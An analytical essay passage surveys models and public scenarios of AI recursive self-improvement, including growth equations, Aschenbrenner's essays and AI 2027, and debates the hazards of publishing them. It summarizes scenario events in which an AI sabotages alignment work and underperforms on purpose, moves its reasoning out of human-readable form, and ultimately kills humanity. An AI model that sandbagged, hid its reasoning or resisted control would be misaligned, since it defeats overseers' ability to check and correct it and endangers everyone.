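Research effort, the other half of the fraction, is just as uncertain. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of their research budget goes to running AI systems as researchers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to running AI coders had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort has been growing faster than anyone assumed, *r* is lower than these figures suggest. The condition for an explosion is mathematically precise, but we can't tell from the data whether it holds.

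### Adding the factories back in

Forethought estimates that the software loop has about a 50% chance of sustaining an acceleration by itself, compared with about 65% for a loop in which AI improves chip technology and 80% for one in which it helps produce more chips. An acceleration is more likely still if all three loops work together. The loops with higher odds are also slower, because they require building factories.

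In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) combine several feedback loops in one model. In the model, better software helps people design better hardware, and a discovery in one field makes research in others more productive. AI also raises economic output, and the extra output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive when the loops together are stronger than the diminishing returns to research, which can happen even if no single loop would be strong enough alone.

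A simple simulation based on recent trends assumes that AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors. It reaches a singularity within six years.

The six years depend on assuming that AI has already taken over all of the software research, so this is not a forecast that starts today. Economists also differ over how much automated research could do without automated production. A review by Trammell and Korinek concludes that machines able to do all the work of production would raise growth dramatically, and that automating research would bring this about sooner but might not be enough by itself. Korinek co-wrote both papers, so the difference probably comes from what each model includes.

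### Queues, apples and clocks

The most common objection is that AI researchers would run out of computing power for their experiments, because a company that suddenly had a million more researchers would still have the same number of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for the final training of its models, and the rest for experiments and other development.

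Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also let experiments use less compute, so researchers can run more of them on the same chips. That helps if small experiments can teach researchers what they need to know. But some algorithms are only useful at large scale, and there is evidence that most past progress has come from these. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which an AI system's capability equals its training compute multiplied by either that compute or the quality of its algorithms, whichever is smaller. With 100 units of compute, raising the quality from 50 to 100 doubles the system's capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 has no effect without more compute. They add that companies may have found large-scale algorithms because they were building large systems. If so, past progress is a poor guide to what researchers could find with a fixed supply of chips.

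Two economists have tried to measure how well labour can substitute for computing power in AI research, but their results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams random amounts of each and measure the results. Because this would be expensive, they also suggest asking managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

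Another objection is that AI may be good at only some of the research. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps in an orchard. The robot picks the apples it can reach, and the harvest rises sharply for a while, but you can infer little from this about how well it will pick higher in the tree.

Something similar can happen when a system has two parts and AI can improve only one. Suppose each part accounts for half the cost of training. Even if AI makes one part free, training still costs half as much as before. Progress would speed up and then stall, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. They expect AI to do best where changes can be tested quickly, as when making a program run faster. A new design for the whole system takes longer to test.

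Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. This is correct in their model, but much of the sceptics' doubt is about whether AI will take over those tasks fast enough. Cunningham and colleagues give a different reason why a spurt might not stay narrow. A system built to do well on benchmarks might happen to discover a method that lets AI learn from very little data, and the gains would then spread to other kinds of work.

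Epoch AI points out that some research has to happen in order, because you can't design the second experiment until you have seen the results of the first. The basic model assumes instead that all the researchers provided by better software can work in parallel. If the need to work in order matters more as the number of researchers grows, a value of *r* estimated when there were a few thousand human researchers will be too high for a population of millions.

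Ord objects to the form of the equation because it treats improvement as a smooth process, when a company has to finish designing and training a system before that system can help with the next one. He calls the time this takes the generation time. To get a singularity, a company must go through infinitely many generations in a finite period, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero.

Ord thinks this is very unlikely, because changing a system's basic training takes months. If each generation doubled AI's abilities but never took less than three months, progress would settle at sixteenfold a year, which is extraordinarily fast but not a singularity. He expects exponential growth at a human pace to speed up to exponential growth at a machine pace, and eventually to level off.

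He also points out that *A* in these models measures efficiency. When *A* rises, a company gets more AI researchers of the same quality, so the equation describes what he calls a "labour explosion" and leaves out the possibility that the researchers get smarter. He therefore regards it as something of a lower bound. The models may overestimate how quickly AI can speed up AI research and underestimate what that research produces.

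### Nine per cent

The simple equation assumes that when software becomes twice as efficient, research effort doubles. This makes sense if AI does all the research. As long as people do much of it, the increase will be smaller. Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out how much smaller.

They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Doubling the efficiency of the algorithms raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. If *r* is 1, the acceleration sustains itself when each extra point adds about 15% to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

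To estimate the actual figure, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from around the time of the older model had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. More recently, Anthropic's staff reported working four times as fast with Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which is well below 15%.

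Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers in a survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% a point. But 9% is an average for the whole period, and the latest point is probably worth more than the first. The threshold also depends on *r*. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the highest estimate in the table, and nothing else changes, the threshold drops to about 7% and the loop has already passed it.

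So the finding that AI progress is not yet feeding on itself is a reasonable best guess, but a different choice of input reverses it. Two of the researchers who wrote the paper work at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In a note on the paper (METR, 2026), they call the calculation "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which AI can become self-amplifying before anyone can see progress speed up, and in which progress can be rapid without being self-amplifying. In this model, companies that share their improvements can make the whole industry self-amplifying even when none of them would be on its own. This last result is closer to Hanson's picture of the intelligence explosion than to Yudkowsky's.

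### What the equations give away

None of these papers explains how to make an algorithm more efficient. The equation shows the effect of doubling *A*, but not how to double it. The papers therefore contain little that would need to be kept secret under MIRI's policy or Conjecture's.

Publishing the models could still do harm, because readers would learn how much they might gain. An official who would forget the remark that "AI may one day improve itself" might bring up "a singularity within six years" in a budget meeting. Davidson and his co-authors explained their 2026 model to business readers in World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. They wrote that growth becomes explosive when each dollar the economy spends on running AI ultimately returns more than a dollar of output. This is a fair summary of the condition, but it also sounds like a description of an investment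 opportunity.

The publicity for a podcast with Korinek, *Will AI transform economic growth?*, calls the findings "more optimistic than even the AI labs' own roadmaps". Eth and Davidson had described much the same process as a danger, and recommended that companies watch for early signs of it and put safeguards in place before automating their research. The mathematics was almost the same in both cases, but the person who wrote the blurb mentioned how large the gains could be and left out the reason for worrying, as Karnofsky had predicted listeners would.

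The AI companies probably learn the least from published estimates. They already have the numbers the economists lack, such as how much they spend on running AI researchers and how much faster their staff work with each new model. An investor or a defence ministry without those numbers can learn more, even from a poor estimate.

The models can also give people less reason to panic or race, for example by showing that the loop is at 9% and needs 15%, or that a singularity requires the generation time to fall to zero. Before presenting any mathematics in his paper, Ord warns that self-improvement could give society less time to respond and let one misaligned AI corrupt all its successors. He mentions speed limits, enforced pauses and bans as possible responses. Karnofsky had also put warnings first in his essays.

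Cunningham and colleagues end their paper by discussing the consequences, and ask readers to imagine Anthropic or the US government having capabilities vastly superior to anyone else's. They present this as a risk, but some readers, such as military leaders, might want it to happen. The paper does not consider whether publishing it could make that outcome more likely. It calls for more publication, and lists figures for AI companies to release, including how much they spend on experiments and what share of their technical advances comes from AI. Ord similarly suggests that governments require the leading companies to report their generation times.

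These figures would help a government notice an acceleration early enough to respond. They would also show each company how close its rivals were to an acceleration, which could make a race more dangerous if the 2013 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman is right. Companies could reduce this risk by reporting confidentially to a regulator, but then outside economists could not check the numbers.

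## 2024 to 2026: dated scenarios are published for a general audience

"Situational Awareness" and *AI 2027*, two long documents by former OpenAI employees, gave dates for the intelligence explosion and introduced the idea to many people outside the field who were unlikely to read a technical paper about it.

### A decade of progress in a year

Leopold Aschenbrenner published "Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead" in June 2024, two months after OpenAI fired him. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he says the company treated his request for outside experts' comments on a safety document as a leak. The essays total 165 pages, and he launched an investment fund for AGI alongside them.

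Aschenbrenner quoted Good's 1965 argument in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, the chapter on the intelligence explosion, and tried to quantify it. He argued that AI could automate AI research without first mastering robotics or biology, because that research happens on computers. He thought AI could match the best human researchers by the end of 2027. By then, he expected, there would be enough chips to run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million such researchers, compared with the few hundred researchers and engineers at a leading laboratory when he wrote.

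Algorithms had been getting about three times as efficient each year, and a decade at that rate would make them about 100,000 times as efficient. Aschenbrenner thought automated researchers could make that decade of progress in a year. This would be only a tenfold acceleration from roughly a millionfold increase in research effort, and he called the estimate conservative.

He thought the most important bottleneck was a shortage of computing power for experiments, but he expected automated researchers to waste less of it. Colleagues at AI laboratories had agreed that most projects could use a third to a tenth of the computing power if researchers avoided bugs and ran only the most informative experiments. He also allowed that the last tenth of a researcher's job might be especially hard to automate, which could delay the tenfold acceleration until 2028, with superintelligence following by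 the end of the decade.

The best counterargument Aschenbrenner had heard came from a friend, James Bradbury, who asked why the tens of thousands of academics already working on machine learning don't contribute more to the leading laboratories' progress if extra research effort speeds it up so much. An obvious answer is that academics don't have enough chips, but then a shortage of chips looks like a bigger problem for Aschenbrenner's millions of researchers too. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, thought algorithms were improving more slowly than Aschenbrenner supposed, too slowly to expect an explosion.

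In another chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner compared a lead in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's advantage in the Gulf War of 1991. The coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years and destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war, losing 292 people while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. He argued that if superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, a lead of one to three years might be just as decisive, and in a fast intelligence explosion a few months might be enough.

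Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to win, and to secure its laboratories before their discoveries reached China. He warned that key breakthroughs would leak within 12 to 24 months, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). He called an international treaty on safety "fanciful". He argued that a government that took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also see that falling a few months behind could mean staying behind permanently.

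He wanted a long lead partly for safety, so that the United States could use some of it to, for example, stop for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion and check that its systems were under control. But he still argued very forcefully from the competition frame that Karnofsky had warned about, and treated caution as something the winner would have room for. Some readers feared that if national security officials first learned about superintelligence from his writing, they would fix on the idea of a zero-sum race before they came across any other.

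Aschenbrenner thought that perhaps a few hundred people in the world understood what was about to happen. He also thought the Chinese Communist Party did not yet recognize the importance of AGI. In the same chapter, he explained how it could catch up if it did, by building more power stations than the United States and stealing the algorithms. He gave Chinese officials a reason to try this, though they could surely have thought of it themselves.

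### How Kokotajlo's team wrote AI 2027

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in mid-2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a non-profit, to write the sequel to *What 2026 looks like* that he had abandoned three years earlier. The team, which the blogger Scott Alexander described in *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), included Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the top of a leaderboard run by the think tank RAND, and Thomas Larsen, who had done safety research at MIRI.

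Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) say they wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing until they reached an ending. They then discarded that draft and wrote another the same way. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, war games in which people play the companies and governments involved, and collected comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts on AI policy and on the technology.

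Alexander then volunteered to rewrite the story in an engaging style. His co-authors say that "the fun parts of the story are his and the boring parts are ours". Cotra had tried to stop people from spreading her graphs without the argument behind them, but this team gave general readers a thriller and put the argument in supplements and expandable boxes. Presenting the scenario this vividly carries the risk that Bostrom called an evocation hazard.

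The team said it aimed for predictive accuracy and hoped the events would not happen. It planned to award thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

### From 1.5 to 50

AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company used to avoid singling out a real one. OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its rivals and concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. AI 2027 measures this speedup with an *AI R&D progress multiplier*. A multiplier of 1.5 means that the company makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it.

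The multiplier applies only to improvements in algorithms, which AI 2027 estimates account for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from adding computing power, which continues at its usual pace. So when the multiplier reaches 10, AI as a whole advances only about five times as fast. The multiplier also includes the time researchers spend waiting for experiments, so a tool that doubles coding speed would much less than double it.

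The multiplier is also a relative speed, so it does not measure how far progress can go. If the cost of training a certain model normally halves every year, a multiplier of 100 would make it halve every 3.65 days. But researchers might run out of improvements after five to ten halvings, which would end the burst in a few weeks.

| Date in the scenario | Stage | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 helps with coding | 1.5 |
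| January 2027 | Agent-2 is nearly as good as the top research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 is a superhuman coder | 4 |
| June 2027 | Copies of Agent-3 do most of the research | 10 |
| August 2027 | AI surpasses people at all AI research | 25 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 replaces Agent-3 | 50 |

"AI 2027" accounts for the shortage of computing power. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders at 30 times human speed. Progress is only four times as fast, because extra coding helps little when the company is short of chips and good ideas about what to test. By June most of the human employees cannot contribute usefully, though research would still slow down by half without the few who can.

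The version that Manuel posted shows how the time between milestones was calculated. It starts from a guess that human researchers alone would need about three and a half years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, and assumes that the multiplier grows exponentially from 5 to 25 along the way. The work would take more than eight months at a constant 5 and less than two at a constant 25. With the multiplier rising from 5 to 25, it takes about four months.

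The division is correct, but nobody had measured the three and a half years or either multiplier. *AI 2027* says that the events of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower than in the story.

Meanwhile China steals Agent-2. In August 2027 American diplomats consider what an AI arms control treaty might look like, but the US government prefers to increase its lead, and Chinese overtures fail. Then OpenBrain's safety researchers begin to suspect Agent-4 of sabotaging their work. When they add random noise to Agent-4, it gets better at some alignment tasks, as if it had been doing them badly on purpose.

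In October a whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. The government sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee OpenBrain. The committee hears the case for taking Agent-4 out of use, but DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is only two months behind.

AI 2027 then splits into two endings. In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, and its AI eventually kills everyone with a bioweapon. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and brings in outside researchers, who help it build systems whose reasoning people can read. The resulting superintelligence obeys the committee. The race ending was written first because it seemed the most plausible, and the slowdown ending was added to show a more hopeful path from the same starting point.

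The race ending is the kind of warning that Karnofsky wanted, since the company that wins the race gets nothing out of it. The slowdown ending is more awkward. Rodriguez and Cox, who made a video about the team's later work, describe the outcome as an irreversible concentration of power, but somebody who expects to be on the committee might like the sound of it. (The authors do prefer the decision to slow down, but they do not endorse many of the choices in either ending.)

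AI 2027 also suggests a few technical advances that OpenBrain might make. In one, its AI stops writing its reasoning in English and instead passes itself long strings of numbers, which might carry more than a thousand times as much information. Vaniver worried in 2019 about forecasters who explain which technologies might fit together. The risk of describing this advance is probably small, because researchers at Meta had already published the idea in 2024. AI 2027 guesses that the leading companies knew of it and had not used it because it made training inefficient.

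### Was it too precise?

In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model behind the dates in AI 2027. AI 2027 had forecast the arrival of the superhuman coder partly by extending METR's trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. The forecast started with 30-minute tasks and assumed that a superhuman coder would have to complete tasks that take people a little over a year. It also assumed that the first doubling in task length would take four months and that each later doubling would take 15% less time than the one before.

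titotal objected that a curve of this kind shoots up to infinity by a certain date almost regardless of where it starts. If "15% easier" means 15% less time, infinitely many doublings take less than 27 months. Getting from 30 minutes to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 12 doublings, or about 23 months, which leads from the scenario's publication in April 2025 to its superhuman coder in March 2027. If AI had been able to manage only 30-second tasks in 2025, it would have needed six more doublings, but these would have added less than three months.

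AI 2027 gave reasons to expect the trend to speed up. People seem to find it easier to go from one-month tasks to two-month tasks than from one-day tasks to two-day tasks. AI would also be doing part of the research by then, and METR's doubling time had already fallen, from seven months for 2019–2025 to four months since 2024. These are decent reasons to expect some acceleration, but they don't establish how much. If each doubling took 5% less time than the last instead of 15%, the same 12 doublings would take about 37 months and the superhuman coder would arrive in spring 2028. With no acceleration, it would arrive in 2029.

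Lifland accepted some of titotal's criticisms and revised the model, and the team released a much improved one that December. By August 2026 the team was making a similar criticism. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that forecasting from task lengths has "huge weaknesses". They said it was unclear how long a task AI would have to complete to show that it had automated coding, and that people disagreed so strongly about the shape of the curve that their predictions could differ vastly.

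Other critics thought the project conveyed more certainty than anyone could have. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a prominent critic of AI forecasts, called it a work of fiction. The authors had not expected everything to happen on schedule. When they published it, their median dates for a superhuman coder ranged from 2028 to 2030, and the most likely single year (the mode) was 2027 or 2028, depending on the author.

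The difference arises because a project can run late by much more than it can finish early. Suppose a project has ten stages, each with an 80% chance of taking one month and a 20% chance of taking six. A planner who assumes the most likely duration for every stage will predict ten months, but the project has only about an 11% chance of finishing that soon, and on average it takes twenty. The scenario was written in much the same way, by asking at each point what would probably happen next.

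In *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), Max Harms predicted that people would look back on the *AI 2027* scenario and think it was too fast. His review appeared on MIRI's blog but gives his own views, not the organisation's. He argued that wars, terrorist attacks and sudden regulation are individually unlikely, but that something of the kind usually happens, and more of these events would slow AI down than speed it up. He wished *AI 2027* had made this warning more prominent instead of putting it in places such as the first footnote.

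In November 2025 the AI Futures Project added a note near the top of the AI 2027 website to explain that 2027 had been its most likely year and that its median estimates were somewhat later. Karnofsky had been careful to put a long time frame in his title, but AI 2027 still names a single year, and anyone who has heard only the title will think the forecast was for that year.

In a round-up of reactions, the AI Futures Project announced two bets with sceptics. Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that there would be no superhuman coder by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, bet $800 against $100 that the new scenario would turn out less accurate than Kokotajlo's earlier one, *What 2026 looks like*. To expect a profit at those odds, the project only had to believe that the new scenario had more than an 11% chance of matching the earlier one's accuracy.

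Critics also argued that the story obscures people's chances to act. Its one big decision comes in October 2027, and the people who might have changed course before then mostly fail to. OpenBrain's rivals ask for regulation in July 2027, when it is too late, and the president defers to advisers from the technology industry. A reader could easily conclude that nothing anyone does before the autumn of 2027 will matter.

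The authors replied that they were trying to predict what people would do, which was a separate question from what people should do. They had explored many other branches while writing, and invited readers to start their own wherever the story first seemed wrong. In June 2025 they published a post of suggestions for readers who wanted to help. This is a fair answer, though it relies on people reading the post as well as the story.

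Harms found the forecast more encouraging than most critics did. He noted that everyone involved saw some chance that transformative AI was still decades away, and that he and Kokotajlo were both more hopeful about superintelligence if it came after 2030. He therefore argued for pushing hard to slow AI down. He no longer believed that researchers had to rush ahead to learn what the dangers were, since they could do useful alignment work on existing systems.

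He also thought the emphasis on recursive self-improvement was one of the best things about *AI 2027*. He wrote that people get distracted by whether an AI is generally intelligent or tells jokes as well as a human, when the danger comes from AI rapidly increasing its own power. He wanted the progress multiplier to become a standard concept. MIRI had kept most of its research private in 2018, and seven years later a post on its blog recommended a detailed public account of an intelligence explosion.

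His main complaints were that the story was too tidy and that no company would have a lead like OpenBrain's. Researchers change jobs, talk at parties and publish their results, so he expected the leading laboratories to stay close together. He also considered the slowdown ending wishful thinking that depended on "wildly optimistic miracles".

### Later, then sooner

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025. On the measures it could check, progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. That average depended heavily on benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The leading companies' revenue was about 80% of the prediction. The whole scenario depends on AI speeding up research, but that speed-up was only 17% of the predicted amount.

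By then the team had moved its forecasts to later dates. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* (2026; roughly, "The end is coming later, AI will no longer destroy the world soon"), a Romanian report based on an article in *The Guardian*, said that the team now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and had forecast superintelligence for 2034. Kokotajlo said that progress seemed somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*, but that his team's forecasts had been later than 2027 from the start. At the end of January, the team published a correction of common misunderstandings.

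The forecast dates then began to move earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. METR's newer measurements showed faster progress, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut his estimate of the task length required for the milestone from three years to one.

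In August, Lifland and his colleagues tried a method that depends less on task lengths. They took the factor by which AI speeds up a company's engineers, subtracted one, and looked at how long the result takes to double. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the result is 0.5. After three doublings it is 4, which means the engineers work five times as fast. The forecasters continued the doublings until they reached the speed-up they expected from an Automated Coder. They also tried extrapolating from revenue. Their forecast dates moved slightly earlier, and they felt somewhat more confident in them.

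The biggest change came on 10 November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that if METR was right, the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed development much. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

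The team published this quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, but doubted that any would change the main conclusions. The estimate it relied on was also very uncertain. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's progress had been anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times its historical rate. At 1.3 times, the speed-up due to AI would be only about 1.2, roughly what OpenBrain has in early 2026 in the scenario, and the world would be well behind the scenario's timeline. A doubled pace also does not prove that the loop has become strong enough to sustain itself, the threshold that Cunningham and colleagues were trying to estimate.

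In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He thought some people were overreacting, and that most of them should have changed their minds months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI described their progress. He also reported that Paul Christiano, whom many in the field regarded as a moderate on takeoff, now thought AI systems might take over within six to twelve months and wanted a pause.

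### Closer rivals and a treaty

The AI Futures Project's later scenarios addressed some of the complaints about *AI 2027*. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (January 2026) gave OpenBrain two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only a month behind. When it was published, several real companies were competing for the lead, as Harms had expected.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, presents a recommended scenario. In it, according to Rodriguez and Cox, the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and verify that both comply. Researchers then spend a decade working cautiously on alignment, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that AI companies should be open about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained system, so that outsiders could check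 their work.

The plan depends on the kind of treaty that Aschenbrenner had called fanciful, and Kokotajlo did not claim it was likely. He told Axios that it was still good to recommend the right thing, even to an audience that would probably not listen. He told Semafor that his team was "not exactly de-growthers". They wanted the growth but thought nobody would enjoy it unless the risks were avoided first. Semafor reported that the plan had already drawn criticism from people who want AI to go faster and dismiss the "doomer" idea that superintelligent AI will inevitably destroy humanity.

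The plan is the fullest answer to the criticism that *AI 2027* hides the chances to act, because it gives governments something to do long before the last moment. But by the time the team expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 after all, only perhaps a year remained to negotiate a treaty. Eight days after its November forecast, the team published a proposal for pacing AI development by changing how companies use their computing power.

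## Had the attention already been drawn? The authors' arguments tested

When *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, Good's idea was sixty years old and several companies were openly trying to build AGI. It is tempting to conclude that one more description of an intelligence explosion could hardly do any harm. But there are at least four ways to defend publishing one, and they make different assumptions:

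- The people able to start an intelligence explosion already know about it.
- The companies would race anyway, and without this forecast they would cite something else.
- Nobody can undo the harm that earlier publicity did, so only the benefits of speaking remain.
- Speaking still does some harm, but the benefits are greater.

Kokotajlo made two of these arguments in his 2025 interview with Jasmine Sun, *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*. He said that the companies would race anyway and that the benefits outweighed the downsides. Karnofsky also acknowledged a downside when he explained why he had published "The Most Important Century". Neither of them argued in these statements that everyone who mattered already knew, or that the damage was already done. Those two arguments still need testing because only they would let an author publish without worrying.

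### Who already knew

Kokotajlo called it a "crazy open secret" that a ton of people at AI companies expected something more or less like *AI 2027* and were too busy making it happen to write about it. This was the closest he came to saying that everybody knew, but he was asking those people to write their own scenarios, not justifying having written his.

The claim is believable about the companies, but it is weak evidence about anyone else. Suppose, for illustration, that 95 of 100 AI laboratory leaders already take an intelligence explosion seriously, as do 1,000 of 10,000 investors and officials. A scenario that convinced all the rest would add 5 laboratory leaders and 9,000 investors and officials. Someone who mostly talks to laboratory leaders could sincerely say that nearly everyone knew, although 89% of the people in the two groups did not.

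Counting everyone equally somewhat understates the strength of the argument, because the head of a laboratory can do far more to start an intelligence explosion than a typical official can. If each laboratory leader counts as much as 1,000 of the others, the people who already knew have about 87% of the influence, and the argument looks much stronger. But laboratory leaders need investors to pay for their chips, and governments can help or stop them, so some of the leaders' influence depends on what the other group believes.

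There is a little evidence about what officials believed. In *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, an interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander on the day *AI 2027* came out, Patel said a Washington political journalist had just told him that none of the political leaders the journalist talked to were aware of even the possibility of much stronger AI, let alone superintelligence. This is second-hand and comes from one journalist, but *AI 2027* also assumes that leaders still need to be alerted. In the scenario's early 2027, OpenBrain decides to use frightening demonstrations to alert the president, hoping that he will cut red tape and perhaps slow its competitors down.

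The same part of the story gives Kokotajlo a partial defence. If companies are going to alert the president in 2027 with better demonstrations than any writer could offer, publishing a scenario in 2025 only alerts him two years sooner, though that is a long time in a race.

Nuclear weapons provide a closer historical test of the claim that publication is harmless if the most capable people already know. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) recounts how staff at the *Progressive* magazine pieced together the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb in the late 1970s and printed it. Probably only four governments, the ones best able to use the mechanism, already knew it. The magazine's staff still accepted that publishing it might help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa to get the bomb, and argued that undermining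 nuclear secrecy was worth that risk.

Somebody may also know about an idea without pursuing it. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed that splitting uranium releases more neutrons than it uses up, so a chain reaction might cause an enormous explosion. He assumed, correctly, that other scientists were doing similar experiments. He told nobody until war broke out, when he confided in colleagues because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb. According to Bostrom and colleagues, these conversations set off Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. He could not tell from what other scientists knew how hard they were trying to build a weapon.

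The main problem with the argument is that many people had heard the idea and dismissed it. Alexander told Patel that Altman, Musk and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had been predicting AGI in three years and superintelligence in five. People thought this was crazy because the chatbots they knew could do little more than a Google search. Alexander wanted the scenario to provide the "transitional fossils", the steps in between that would make the prediction believable. If it succeeded, it gave readers a reason to act on something they had ignored, which is inconsistent with arguing that they already knew.

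Alexander had been thinking about the subject for at least a decade, but reading the scenario as a giant spreadsheet still made it much more concrete for him. He said he saw why people were so worried about an arms race with China, since in that situation there would obviously be one. He drew a cautious conclusion, but someone at a defence ministry could draw a different one from the same experience.

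### Harm already done

The argument that past harm cannot be undone begins with a sound point. Even if the early warnings helped to create DeepMind and OpenAI, staying silent in 2025 would not have closed those companies, so an author deciding whether to publish should count only the effects of publishing now.

Those effects are not necessarily all good. Bostrom's point about salience still applies, because investors decide every year how much to spend on AI, and elections bring in officials who have never thought about it.

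The argument is stronger when new publicity is small compared with what already exists. A blog post that repeats Good's paper to people who have read it probably does no harm. *AI 2027*, by contrast, was meant to reach people whom earlier work had not. To do this, its team spent more than half a year on it, hired web designers and had Alexander rewrite it several times.

### "But China!"

Kokotajlo worried most that AI companies would put *AI 2027* in their investor pitch decks, raise more money and go faster. He also expected them to cite it as a reason for cutting corners on safety, saying "But China!" or pointing to another company that cared less about safety.

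He answered that the companies would be rationalising what they already wanted to do, and that without *AI 2027* they would find another reason. He therefore did not think his team made much difference to their fundraising or behaviour.

He seems right about their behaviour. In 2015 Altman needed no scenario to conclude that someone other than Google should build AGI first. The answer is weaker on fundraising, because a pitch has to persuade undecided investors, who don't care whether the company is rationalising. AI companies have an obvious interest in saying that superintelligence is coming soon, and Alexander told Patel that this makes it hard for people to trust anyone in AI. He trusted Kokotajlo because, when Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he had been willing to lose millions of dollars in equity rather than promise never to criticise the company. A company could easily replace *AI 2027* with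 another optimistic chart, but it would have more trouble finding another critic who had been willing to give up that much money to speak freely.

"Not much difference" can also be a lot of money. If a company would have raised $10 billion anyway and a frightening quotation from a well-known critic brings in 1% more, the critic has helped it to raise $100 million. (These figures are invented, and the true effect could be zero.)

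A company that said "But China!" could also find some support in his remarks. He told Patel that it would be quite bad if China got superintelligence before the United States, and that America could not slow down unilaterally and let China take the lead. He added that if America raced flat out, it would lose control of its AI. A lobbyist can quote the remarks about China and leave out the warning about losing control, as Karnofsky had feared.

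The claim that the forecast makes little difference has a more general problem. If companies ignore the forecast except when it suits them, it won't persuade them to slow down, and any benefit has to come through the public and governments. But that audience includes investors and ambitious officials. A scenario that persuades one senator to demand regulation is probably persuasive enough to make another demand a Manhattan Project. Kokotajlo could reasonably expect more of the first reaction than the second, but he can't assume that the story has a large influence on the first and almost none on the second.

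### The bus and the cliff

Kokotajlo also said that people need to know where the world is heading, and hoped that the more they thought about the dangers, the more they would steer away from them. He told Sun he would feel silly going around saying that we seemed to be headed off a cliff but that nobody should mention it in case the bus driver accelerated. The best hope, he said, was to get the driver to brake. He added that the concern "does keep me up at night a bit".

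The comparison is persuasive because no driver wants to go off a cliff, so a driver who understands the warning brakes. AI companies are more like several buses racing towards what their drivers believe is a gold mine, with a cliff somewhere before it that some of them doubt is there. A driver warned only of the cliff might brake, but a forecast of an intelligence explosion has to mention the gold mine too, and a driver who hears about both might not. Still, in the race as in Kokotajlo's bus, the passengers have no way to stop the driver if nobody tells them about the cliff.

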